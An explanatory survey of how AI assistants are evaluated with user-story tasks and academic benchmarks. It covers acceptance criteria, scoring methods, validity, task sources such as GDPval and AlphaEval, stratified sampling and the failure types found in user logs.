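# Combining user-story tasks with academic benchmarks when evaluating AI assistants

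## What user-story tasks and academic benchmarks are

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests made in ordinary language, often using tools such as web search. People who build, buy or study assistants evaluate them in two broad ways. A user-story task gives the assistant a job that a user might bring, such as rewriting a tense email, and evaluators judge whether the result would have served that user. An academic benchmark is a fixed, shared set of questions or problems with a standard scoring rule, built to measure a named ability. Researchers have run the two side by side since at least 2022, and the results have sometimes led to opposite conclusions.

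Academic benchmarks are older and more familiar than user-story tasks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset joined to a metric, which a research community adopts as a common basis for comparing methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds a third part, the "phenomenon" that the dataset and metric are meant to measure. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the dataset is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's final answer matches the stored one. Benchmark results can have a large influence. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces part of the collapse in AI funding after 1987 to poor results on a speech benchmark, and the revival of neural networks in 2012 to a good result on ImageNet,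 an image-classification benchmark.

### The user story

The user story comes from software development. Kent Beck introduced it in the late 1990s as part of Extreme Programming, a method of building software in short cycles while working closely with the customer. According to *User Story* (Fowler, 2013), he wanted something more conversational than a long specification, so the essence of a feature goes on one note card and the customer and programmer work out the details later. The usual wording dates from 2001 and comes from Connextra, a British company. Agile Alliance's *User Story Template* gives it as "As a… I want to… So that…", with the three clauses naming a role, a goal and a benefit. Its example is a bank customer who wants to withdraw cash from a machine to avoid the branch's queues and closing times.

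Lucassen, Dalpiaz and colleagues surveyed 182 software practitioners for *The Use and Effectiveness of User Stories in Practice* and found that 59% used this template and another 10% used it without the "so that" clause. Their interviewees still considered the reason essential because it reduced confusion and left developers free to choose how to meet the need. Fowler similarly argues that the reason helps a team get from what customers think they want to what they need.

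A story on a card is incomplete by design. In *Essential XP*, Jeffries describes three parts of a story: the card, the conversation that fills in the requirement, and the confirmation, in which the customer tells the programmers how she will check that the work meets her needs. These checks are the acceptance criteria, the conditions that must hold before the user's goal counts as reached. Teams often write them in a "Given, When, Then" form, which states the situation, the event and the expected result. Stories have well-tested quality checklists, but in *ReqEvolve*, Fahim and Ferrari (2026) say they know of no established quality framework for acceptance criteria. That gap matters more in AI evaluation than in software development because the criteria decide the score.

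### From a story to a test item

Suppose a tenant tells an AI assistant that her boiler broke last week, her flat has no heating, and she has rung the landlord twice and heard nothing. She wants a firm but polite letter to send him. She gives no names, dates, address or country.

To turn this into a test item, an evaluator starts by writing out the story: as a tenant without heating, I want a firm but polite letter to my landlord, so that he repairs the boiler soon and we stay on good terms. The role and the goal are in the tenant's message. The benefit is partly a guess, and it's worth checking with her or someone in her position because the test depends on it. If she were preparing a legal claim, a full dated record would matter more than good relations. Fahim and Ferrari built a system that faces the same difficulty in software. When a social network user asks it for "people to connect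 with", it has to choose among several readings (people nearby with similar interests, past collaborators, people active in the same discussions) before it writes any code.

Next, the evaluator sets the context by keeping the tenant's message as she typed it, gaps included, and writing a separate fact sheet with what the tenant knows but left out: the landlord's name, the dates of the two calls, and the address. The assistant sees only the message. Filling the gaps in advance would make the item easier to grade but remove much of what makes the request hard.

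Then the evaluator writes the acceptance criteria. A language model can draft them, but people should settle the final list. The tool described in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) works this way: several models propose criteria and a reviewer selects, edits or regenerates them. For the tenant, a usable list might be:

1. The letter reports the broken boiler and the lack of heating.
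2. It mentions both phone calls.
3. It requests a repair by a definite date, or leaves a marked space for one.
4. It contains no name, date, event or law that the tenant did not supply or that the assistant had no basis for.
5. A reader in the landlord's place would find it firm, and would not find it insulting or threatening.
6. The tenant could send it after filling in the marked spaces.

The evaluator also has to decide how much interaction to allow. In a one-reply test, an assistant that only asks for the dates fails because it has produced no letter, although many users would welcome the question. In a longer test, a person, or a second language model working from the fact sheet, plays the tenant and answers. Finally, two graders try the criteria on a few sample letters, and the evaluator rewrites any criterion they keep disagreeing on, probably criterion 5.

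A program can carry out this last stage for software, but it can test much less of a letter. Fahim and Ferrari's system turns acceptance criteria into executable tests and runs the new code against them. On 72 requests for new features, it succeeded on the first attempt 89.2% of the time.

### The nearest academic items

Two kinds of benchmark item come close to the tenant's request. One is a multiple-choice law question, with a short case about a lease and a failed heating system followed by four statements about the landlord's duties, one of them correct. The other is a format-following item, such as an instruction to write to a landlord in exactly three paragraphs and under 150 words, using the word "boiler" twice and no exclamation marks.

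| | Law question | Format-following item | Tenant's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A tidy case in an examiner's wording, with four options | An instruction made of countable constraints | An informal message with gaps |
| Context | All relevant facts, plus general legal knowledge | Nothing beyond the instruction | Some facts in the message, others known only to the tenant |
| Interaction | One answer | One reply | One reply, or an exchange with the tenant |
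| Scoring | Match with the stored answer | A program that counts | Acceptance criteria applied by a grader |

An assistant could answer the law question correctly and still write a letter that alienates the tenant's landlord. It could also satisfy every constraint of the format item with a rude letter that gives an invented date. But failures on the academic items are easier to interpret. If the tenant's letter misstates the landlord's duties, the assistant may not know the law, or it may know the law but have guessed the wrong country. A wrong answer to the law question is much stronger evidence that the assistant doesn't know the law.

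### A range between the two

Few tests are purely user-story tasks or purely academic benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-language request. About 32% used partly real tasks, such as shopping errands collected from real people and carried out on a mock website. Another 37% used exam-style and similar representative questions, and 41% used tasks constructed for the benchmark. The shares overlap because one benchmark can use several types of task.

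Exam questions are at the academic end of this range. Logged prompts, which people typed to a real system for their own reasons, are much closer to real use. Their wording is authentic, but the original user is no longer available, so the grader has to guess what they meant and nobody can answer the assistant's questions. Deciding whose prompts to sample is also difficult. For expert-written work tasks, a lawyer or an accountant writes up a job from practice, with the documents it needs and the criteria a colleague would apply. These tasks have rich context, but their wording is an expert's. Live use is at the far end, where a real tenant sends the letter and the landlord may or may not ring back. The stakes are real, but nobody can rerun the situation with a second assistant under the same conditions. This order is rough, because logged prompts are phrased more naturally than expert tasks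 but are poorer in nearly everything else.

### Scoring methods

The simplest method is exact match, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. Bean and colleagues found it in 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and 41% used nothing else. It takes little computing and is repeatable, but it works only where one short answer is right. Looser versions give partial credit. ROUGE-L, for instance, measures the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the response and a reference text, even if other words come in between. A good letter to the landlord would score badly if its wording differed from the reference letter's.

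A program check tests a property of the response instead of comparing it with an answer key. For example, it can test whether code runs, whether a letter stays under 150 words, or whether the assistant booked the right flight. It can accept many different correct responses, as long as someone can define "correct" in code.

Where nobody can, evaluators use a rubric, a written list of criteria for marking a free-form response. The six criteria for the tenant's letter become a rubric once the evaluator adds a rule for marking them, such as one point each. The evaluator may also make one criterion a gate, which means that good marks on the other criteria cannot make up for failing it. Criterion 4 is the obvious candidate, because an invented date could hurt the tenant however well the letter reads.

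Pairwise comparison skips the criteria. A grader sees two responses to one request and picks the better. From many such choices an evaluator can compute an Elo rating for each model, a method borrowed from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to about 64%, and a lead of 300 raises it to about 85%. After each comparison the winner takes points from the loser, and an upset moves both ratings more than an expected result does. The ratings are purely relative, so a model can rank first with letters that no tenant should send if the other models' letters are worse.

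Rubrics and pairwise comparisons both need a grader, and people are slow, expensive and not fully consistent. An LLM judge is a language model that grades in their place. Bean and colleagues found LLM judges in 17% of the benchmarks they reviewed and human ratings in 13%. An LLM judge's grades depend heavily on its instructions. Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, had ten models grade 153 user stories that three people had already graded, on points such as how clearly a story gives its reason. They tried a bare prompt, a shortened guide and the full guide that the human graders had written, with rules and an example for each mark. They concluded that the models graded reliably when they had clear criteria. Those models are now old, but the point about written criteria also applies to human graders.

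### Validity

A score is useful only as evidence for a claim. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a test is meant to measure how well an assistant writes letters of complaint. If graders tend to give long letters higher marks, the score partly measures length. Academic benchmarks have the same problem. A model can get a law question right and still lose the mark because it answered in a full sentence when the scoring program accepts only the letter of an option. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such formatting skills separately, and 21% of the benchmarks in their review required a structured output format.

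Ecological validity is the degree to which behaviour in a test matches behaviour in real use. The tenant item has a fair amount because it keeps the tenant's own wording and omissions. It would lose some if the person playing the tenant answered every question promptly and in full, because real users get sidetracked, misremember, and mention relevant facts late, such as that the boiler is shared with the neighbour's flat.

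Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a separately measured outcome. To establish it for the letter task, an evaluator would score several assistants on the task, then follow real tenants who used each one and count how many sent the letter, or how many got their boilers repaired within two weeks. A test can have predictive validity without resembling real use. Law questions, for example, would have it for this purpose if the assistants that answered them correctly also wrote letters that got boilers repaired.

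Bean and colleagues treat ecological and predictive validity as aspects of construct validity. They found that only 53% of benchmark papers offered any evidence that their test measured what it was meant to, and only 31% compared the test with a more realistic setting.

### Two early combined evaluations

OpenAI's InstructGPT was one of the first assistants evaluated with both kinds of test. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text, and trained it further on example answers and people's rankings of its outputs. For the user half of the evaluation, they used prompts submitted to OpenAI's models by customers whose prompts were not in the training data. About 40 contractors compared the responses of different models, rated each response from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no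 questions such as whether it followed the instruction. For the academic half, they used public language datasets.

On the customers' prompts, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the new training had lowered performance on some of the public datasets, namely SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. This hardly changed the contractors' preferences. Their ratings had therefore barely reflected a real loss of ability, which the team might have missed without the public datasets.

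Ouyang and colleagues also trained two more copies of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. On customers' prompts, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to these copies 78% and 79% of the time. They attribute this to public datasets favouring tasks that a program can grade easily, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

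The results from the user half call for some caution. InstructGPT had trained on prompts from the same platform, while the FLAN and T0 copies had not. The contractors also had to guess what customers intended, and they agreed only about 73% of the time. Some of these worries turned out to be minor. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and so did graders working from prompts that customers had written for the older GPT-3.

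Later in 2022, Wang, Kordi and colleagues combined the two kinds of evaluation more deliberately in *Self-Instruct*. They had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 instructions, with example answers, from 175 handwritten ones, and then trained it on them. For the academic benchmark, they used 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a standard collection, with 100 examples per task, scored by ROUGE-L. Because that collection leaned towards classification, they also wrote 252 new instructions for things people might want from a model, in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two authors graded the responses from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid) without knowing which model had written each one.

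The two halves ranked the models differently. On the standard collection, a GPT-3 trained on the collection's training tasks scored 49.5 and the self-instructed model 39.9. On the user-oriented instructions, the self-instructed model won by a large margin and came within five percentage points of an early InstructGPT when grades of A and B counted as acceptable. Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to similar style and formatting in the collection's training and test tasks. A milder form of the same objection applies to the user-oriented test. They and their labmates wrote the 175 starting instructions, and some of them also wrote the 252 test instructions. By the paper's own measure of word overlap, the starting set resembled the user-oriented test (0.34) more than it resembled the standard one (0.21). Each model therefore did best on the test most similar to its training data.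 The grading seems sound enough, since the two graders agreed moderately on the four grades and substantially on whether a response was acceptable.

Neither team combined its two halves into a single score, which would have required choosing weights. Wang and colleagues also found that as they added self-generated training instructions, the score on the standard collection stopped improving after a few hundred, while the grades on user-oriented instructions kept rising until about 16,000. A team that watched only the academic score would have stopped adding instructions far too early.

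## How user-story tasks are built and whom they represent

The two early evaluations took their user requests from one company's customers and from a small group of researchers. Evaluators have since added requests from volunteers who report what they asked an assistant, professionals who write up tasks from their own work, companies that already deploy AI systems, and language models that play the user. Each source overrepresents some people and requests, so a score on user-story tasks supports claims only about the people and requests those tasks came from.

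### Logged requests

*A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes WildBench as a set of 1,024 English questions from ChatGPT logs, sorted into 12 types of task. WildBench's subtitle refers to "challenging tasks from real users in the wild", so the benchmark samples hard requests and is probably a poor guide to typical ones.

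Wang, Mo and colleagues object instead that the logs of a single service cover only people who could access it and chose it for the task. Someone who uses ChatGPT for code and another assistant for letters will look like a programmer in ChatGPT's logs. AlignBench, a set of 683 Chinese questions from the logs of the assistant ChatGLM, has the same weakness.

### Requests that volunteers report

Wang, Mo and colleagues wanted to reach users of many services, so they built their own dataset, User Reported Scenarios, from a questionnaire. In February 2024 they recruited people through X, WeChat and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They asked each person for five to ten real conversations with an assistant, the name of the service, and the purpose of the request. The questionnaire offered six purposes: factual questions, professional problems, help with text, advice, creative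 ideas and leisure.

The team then checked the formats, removed each person's duplicates and kept the first valid question from each conversation. Outside reviewers took out low-quality cases and checked for personal information. This left 1,846 cases, 1,014 in English and 832 in Chinese, from 712 people in 23 countries who had used 15 services. That is an average of 2.6 cases per person, about half the minimum requested in the questionnaire.

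The procedure probably makes the requests less sensitive than real ones. Participants chose which conversations to submit and were warned in the questionnaire that these might become public. A person who had asked about a debt or a rash had good reason to submit something else. The published examples include questions about what bitcoin is, the best order for watching the Marvel films, and an English name for a cat. Keeping only the first question also removes whatever the user explained later. Wang, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their recruits are not a random sample of users.

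GPT-4 graded ten models' answers to 1,024 of the cases on a scale of 1 to 10. For each case it received the user's purpose, five criteria suited to that purpose, and a reference answer that counted as an 8. GPT-4 had also written the reference answers, and the team checked them by hand. Average scores for the six purposes correlated at 0.95 with the satisfaction that 420 participants reported, and the models' scores correlated at 0.94 with a ranking built from 400 comparisons by five people. These correlations are encouraging but based on few data points, six for the first and at most ten for the second. Wang, Mo and colleagues noticed that a few models asked for more detail instead of answering, which may count as a failure in a test that allows only one reply.

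### Tasks written by professionals

The questions in User Reported Scenarios average about 30 tokens (word pieces). The tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, would take a professional seven hours on average. To choose the occupations for *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and selected the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

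Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, then wrote tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished work. The writers matched their requests to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. At least three people reviewed every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation.

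Experts in the same occupation graded the work by ranking unlabelled pieces, including the human expert's version. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

GDPval represents a well-paid professional who works at a computer, knows exactly what she wants, and includes the full context in her request. The set excludes tasks that involve physical work, personal data, proprietary software, or communication with other people, as well as tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the models did worse. The tenant with the broken boiler would not appear in GDPval, because nobody pays her to write to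 her landlord and her message lacks the dates.

Five public tasks per occupation is also a small sample of anyone's job. Mercor, a company that sells evaluations and training data, runs an extended version of GDPval and publishes scores on both. Of two Anthropic models, Opus 5 beats Fable 5 on the public tasks, 85.6% to 78.6%, but loses to it on the extended version, 62.9% to 65.3%. The extended version may be harder, or some models may have had more exposure to the public tasks. The public scores alone don't show which model is better at this kind of work.

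### Tasks from companies that deploy agents

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its 94 tasks from seven companies instead of from individuals. The tasks cover fields such as recruitment, investment research, procurement and clinical trials. They test agents, which are models combined with software that lets them carry out many steps with tools.

The researchers spent about a month with each company, partly because the first description of a job was rarely complete. One company said it needed Word documents converted to a data format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the job also involved identifying the phases of a clinical trial, extracting the rules that trigger each visit, matching them to form fields and checking the constraints. They deliberately kept the vagueness of the companies' requests in the finished tasks. They then revised the tasks and scoring three or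 four times per company.

The scoring method depends on the task. In one recruitment task, the agent must pick six of 24 CVs, and a program compares its choice with the people the company actually interviewed. Another program checks whether a purchasing plan meets its constraints at the lowest cost. An LLM judge grades research reports against a rubric. Every task combines at least two methods into a score between 0 and 1, and the overall average weights the six fields equally, whether a field has 11 tasks or 23.

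These tasks are realistic, but the user they represent is the company. An agent loses points for spotting a strong candidate the company overlooked, and the applicants' interests do not affect the score. The seven partners are also a small, self-selected group, and none of them does legal, educational or creative work. Some raised their standards during the project as agents improved, so scores from a few months apart may not mean the same thing.

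The LLM judge may also have favored reports from the top-scoring agent, since both used Claude Opus 4.6. Lu and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with those of two experts on 1,000 rubric points. It agreed with the stricter expert 85% of the time and the more lenient one 90% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 85% of the time. However, these overall figures can't rule out that the judge was more lenient toward reports written by its own model.

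### Simulated users

With a language model playing the user, evaluators can test thousands of times, at low cost, whether an assistant asks good questions.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to play travellers who need flights, accommodation, rental cars or restaurants. The researchers collected 82 preferences and wrote several indirect ways of expressing each one. A traveller who wants a direct flight might mention only that her schedule is packed and she likes to spend little time in transit. A program combines preferences at random into scenarios. The paper's table lists 471 test scenarios, but its text gives 417.

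At the start, the assistant learns only the outline of the trip. The simulated traveller reveals a preference when the assistant asks about the right subject, or volunteers one after several turns without progress. The assistant can search a prepared database of suitable, unsuitable and irrelevant options, and has to choose one within 20 turns. The best option scores 1 point, an option that meets every preference but is not the best value scores 0.8, and anything else scores 0.

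An older benchmark, tau-bench (2024), also combines a simulated user, tools and a multi-turn conversation, and it scores the outcome by fixed rules. Qian and colleagues criticise it and similar benchmarks because automatically generated goals are often longer and less natural than anything a person would type. Their own random combinations guarantee variety, but nobody knows how many real travellers want each one, so an average over them doesn't represent any particular population.

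A simulated user also has to stay in character. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models detailed personal profiles and everyday errands that each depended on one trait the errand never mentioned. For instance, a model with a vegan's profile should order dinner without meat. The best of 20 model configurations kept to its profile on 84.7% of the tasks. Models passed all four versions of the same errand (questionnaire, chat, web page and desktop program) only 38% to 64% of the time.

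Such lapses can distort an evaluation. If a model playing the tenant stops acting on her wish to stay on good terms with her landlord, it may push the assistant towards a threatening letter and then mark the letter down. Even if the model follows the profile perfectly, real people who fit the profile may behave differently.

### Three meanings of "representative"

A set of tasks can be representative in at least three senses. It can match frequency of use, so that common requests make up most of the set. It can weight tasks by the economic value of the work. Or it can cover different people's needs, with enough tasks to report a separate result for each group and each kind of need, however rare.

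These targets conflict. A message from someone who has taken too many tablets matters far more than another request for a cat name, but it is rare and no employer pays for it, so a set that followed frequency or wages would include hardly any such messages.

The choice of weighting can change which model wins. In User Reported Scenarios, Claude 3 Opus finished just ahead of Qwen-max, 7.50 to 7.48, when every case counted once. If each of the six purposes counts equally instead, Qwen-max leads by 7.40 to 7.38, mainly because it was better at helping with text. The gap is tiny and both models are long out of date, but both calculations use the same answers.

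In AlphaEval, similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenAI's Codex software scored 53.5, and Gemini 3 Pro running in Anthropic's Claude Code scored 50.8. But when Lu and colleagues multiplied each field's score by the estimated cost of having people do the work, Gemini was slightly ahead, at $89,000–133,000 against $86,000–129,000. This calculation assumes a half-right answer is worth half the money, which is doubtful for clinical trials, where one wrong date can invalidate every later visit.

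### What people use assistants for

How often people use an AI assistant for a task is easier to measure than how much they need help with it, but the measured frequency depends heavily on the data source. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) analysed an Anthropic dataset that links more than four million Claude.ai prompts to O*NET tasks. Of the 35,014 tasks, the top 100 accounted for just over half of all prompts and the top 500 for just under 80%. A strictly proportional sample of 200 prompts would therefore include only about 40 from the remaining 34,500 or so tasks.

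Miller and Tang sorted the top 100 tasks into six common uses, often assigning several uses to one task. Technical assistance was relevant to 65% of this activity, reviewing work to 59%, writing and other generation to 26%, information retrieval and summarising to 17% each, and structuring data to 4%.

The mix of tasks looks quite different in other populations. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up more than half of the customer prompts behind InstructGPT. In User Reported Scenarios, factual questions account for 31% of cases and help with text for only 7%. The sources use different categories and come from different years, which explains part of the contrast, but each figure also reflects who happened to use one service or answer one questionnaire.

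Whom the data appear to represent also depends on whether prompts or people are counted. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of employees who used AI at work had non-technical jobs, and they suggest that programmers dominate the Claude.ai data because they go back and forth with the assistant many times. If so, programmers' share of prompts would be larger than their share of users. O*NET labels also distort the data, since a private request such as the tenant's has to go under some occupation's task.

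Miller and Tang then compared the six uses with about 20 benchmarks that AI companies commonly reported. They found benchmarks for technical assistance, information retrieval and summarising. In a wider search, they found two for generation and none for reviewing work or structuring data.

Part of this gap comes from the labelling method, which allowed several labels per task but gave each benchmark only the one it tested most directly. Correcting faulty software counted as both technical assistance and reviewing work, while SWE-bench, a benchmark built from reported problems in real software projects, counted only as technical assistance. The gap is more convincing for other kinds of review, such as commenting on the tone of an email.

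### Coverage of paid work

If the goal is to measure economic value, O*NET provides an existing list of occupations and tasks to cover. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET's 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. An LLM judge tagged each benchmark prompt with every task it seemed to match, and a task counted as covered if it had at least five prompts.

By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%, in 208 occupations. They include tasks from 29 of the 36 computer and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of the 62 in education and libraries. Mercor estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. Occupations with high total wages are better covered, so there are many prompts for lawyers' tasks but hardly any for those of legal secretaries and court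 clerks.

Mercor has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because readers who see more gaps are likely to buy more evaluations. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company sells evaluation and training data to AI laboratories and other companies, and that it raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion.

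Mercor acknowledges that the map's results are provisional and that an incomplete list of benchmarks must understate coverage. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family and left out those that leading models have nearly mastered. Finally, it prioritised benchmarks in which the model does the work itself over those in which it answers questions or gives advice. This last choice matters more for evaluating assistants, because answering questions is much of what they do.

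*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* uses broader categories and reports much higher coverage, with GDPval alone covering 47.8% of work activities and all the benchmarks examined covering 56.5% together. Work activities are general enough for many occupations to share, so a few tasks can cover a lot of them. Neither analysis gives the true coverage, but both find that benchmarks include too little office and administrative work, for which US employers pay $869.8 billion a year, and too little management work, for which they pay $1,326.3 billion. By comparison, they pay $563.6 billion for computer and mathematical work.

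O*NET is incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports on a Stanford working paper that used interviews with workers in six occupations to identify 79 tasks the database lacks. Even a complete list of paid tasks would leave out the tenant, whose task is not paid work.

### Academic benchmarks under the same test

Academic benchmarks are also samples, drawn from all the questions that could test an ability. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning the developers used whatever datasets were readily available, and another 27% relied on it in part. Only 17% used any random sampling. Since 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks, one team's convenience sample can end up in many later benchmarks.

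Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's results on AIME do not predict how it will handle larger numbers.

A benchmark can also cover less than its name suggests. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for checking this. The user describes a need in ordinary language, and a language model writes three sample questions for it. The tool then searches for similar items among tens of thousands from more than 20 benchmark suites, and a second model call discards those that are clearly off topic.

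The researchers found far fewer benchmark items for programming in Go than for programming in Python. A team that chooses an assistant by its programming score may therefore be relying on a measure of mainly Python ability. A test of Hindu knowledge covers the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of the religion's texts. The researchers also warn that a poetry benchmark may not include any haiku tasks.

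About 89% of the tool's results for school subjects were relevant, compared with 56% for concrete requests, such as tips for winter gardening. Diddee and colleagues think the benchmarks may contain few items that match such requests. That is plausible, but a search can also miss items that exist, so an empty result is a reason to look further before concluding that the benchmarks have a gap.

### A sampling plan for 200 tasks

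Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling. In a stratified sample, the evaluator sorts the requests into groups and draws at random from each, at a rate she chooses for that group. She can therefore sample rare, high-stakes requests at a much higher rate than common ones, as long as she records the rates.

Suppose a team runs a general-purpose assistant and has a log of 100,000 requests from users who have agreed to research use. A language model sorts the requests first, and people check its work. A request counts as high-stakes if a bad answer could seriously harm the user's health, finances, housing or legal position. The team wants 200 tasks, 50 of them high-stakes. These numbers are invented.

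| Group | Requests in the log | Tasks drawn | Sampling probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 40,000 | 50 | 1/800 | 800 |
| Facts and explanations | 30,000 | 40 | 1/750 | 750 |
| Technical and work problems | 24,000 | 40 | 1/600 | 600 |
| Everyday advice | 5,000 | 20 | 1/250 | 250 |
| High-stakes requests | 1,000 | 50 | 1/20 | 20 |

Each task's weight is 1 divided by its sampling probability, so the weight equals the number of logged requests the task represents. A proportional sample of 200 would have contained about two high-stakes requests.

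The team turns each request into a user-story task with acceptance criteria and runs the assistant. Let w be a task's weight, and let y be 1 if the response meets the criteria and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated share of all logged requests that the assistant would handle well is

(sum of w × y) / (sum of w).

If the assistant passes 45 of the 50 writing tasks, 36 of the 40 factual ones, 32 of the 40 technical ones, 14 of the 20 advice tasks and 25 of the 50 high-stakes ones, it passes 152 of the 200 tasks in the test set, or 76%. With the weights, its estimated pass rate for the log is 86,200 out of 100,000, or about 86%. Neither percentage shows that the assistant failed half of the high-stakes tasks, so the team should report that result separately.

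Oversampling costs a little precision. If N is the size of the log, N_h and n_h are the requests and tasks in a group, and p_h is the group's pass rate, the standard error of the weighted estimate is

√( Σ (N_h/N)² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h ).

The overall standard error here is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a proportional sample. But for high-stakes requests alone, it falls from about 35 points, which is too large to be useful, to about 7.

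The same method can ensure that small groups of users are represented. If 100 of the high-stakes requests are in languages other than English and the team wants at least ten of them in the sample, it splits the last row of the table in two. Ten tasks from those 100 requests get a weight of 10 each, and 40 tasks from the other 900 get a weight of 22.5 each.

The weights cannot make up for requests that had no chance of selection. If reviewers throw out every request that contains personal details, the sample will lose many medical and legal ones. It is better to keep such a request, replace the names and dates with invented ones, and leave its sampling probability unchanged. The team should also log each exclusion and the reason for it.

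People who don't use the assistant are missing from the log. Interviews or expert-written tasks can fill some of that gap, but these tasks have no sampling probability, so their results belong on a separate line of the report. Because the sampling probabilities of the 200 logged tasks are recorded, a team can later change how it weights them, for example by economic value, without drawing a new sample.

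## Failures that user-story tasks reveal

Failures on academic questions are easier to interpret, but those questions don't test much of what can go wrong when the tenant with the broken boiler asks for a letter. The assistant might misunderstand what kind of letter she wants, invent a date it should have asked for, write three pages, insult the landlord, or respond badly when she complains. The product on her phone might also perform worse than the model that evaluators tested.

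### How often each failure occurs

In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted such failures in conversations with a mainstream Chinese assistant. Most of the researchers work on Tencent's Yuanbao assistant, and the rest are at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. They built 7,400 test cases from more than 70,000 interactions with users who had agreed to share their logs. In 2,000 cases, a model predicts whether the user liked or disliked a response. In another 4,900, it writes a new response to replace one that received explicit negative feedback. In the last 500, it replies to a user's complaint.

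Users rarely press the dislike button (65 times in a sample of 40,000 conversations), so the team also inferred dissatisfaction from what users did next. They studied the messages around explicit dislikes and wrote rules to detect other signs of dissatisfaction. A program used overlapping wording to find users who repeated a request (10,337 instances) or rephrased it (4,773), and set phrases to find complaints (199) and dismissals (187). It also flagged 756 cases of "skimming", in which the user sent the next message within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per unit of response length. A language model then checked the matches.

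These signs are not equally reliable. A complaint is hard to misinterpret, but someone might repeat a request just to get a second version. The skimming rule is also cruder than it looks. If length is measured in characters, only the 30-second limit matters for responses longer than 200 characters, and the disliked responses in the test average 836 characters.

The team had Claude Opus 4.7 describe the main problem with each of 1,000 disliked responses, then grouped the descriptions and had people check them. Excess length or repetition was the most common problem (34.3%), followed by incomplete work (24.8%), misunderstood intent (11.5%), factual errors (11.0%) and unreliable information (10.1%). Five rarer types, including wrong format and wrong tone, made up the remaining 8.3%. Nearly four in five responses had a main problem other than wrong or unreliable information. However, each response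 has only one label, and users don't give a reason when they click dislike, so these shares depend on a model's interpretation of why someone was unhappy.

### Misread intent

If a tenant wants to stay on good terms with her landlord and the assistant writes her a formal notice of legal action, it has misread her request. A benchmark question with a fixed answer can't reveal this mistake, because ambiguity is a defect in such questions and a careful writer rewrites or discards the ambiguous ones.

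Users often clarify what they want only after seeing a response that misses it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this habit in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*. They took 12,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and used each user's follow-up messages to extract what the user had wanted from the first response. The average conversation revealed 2.91 such expectations, many of them about practical usefulness.

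GPT-4o graded six models' responses from 1 to 5 on how well they met these expectations. GPT-4o's own responses had the highest average, 2.72. The models also guessed up to ten expectations from the opening request alone, and even the best model found only a limited share of the real ones. The five models other than GPT-4o had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all six are now old.

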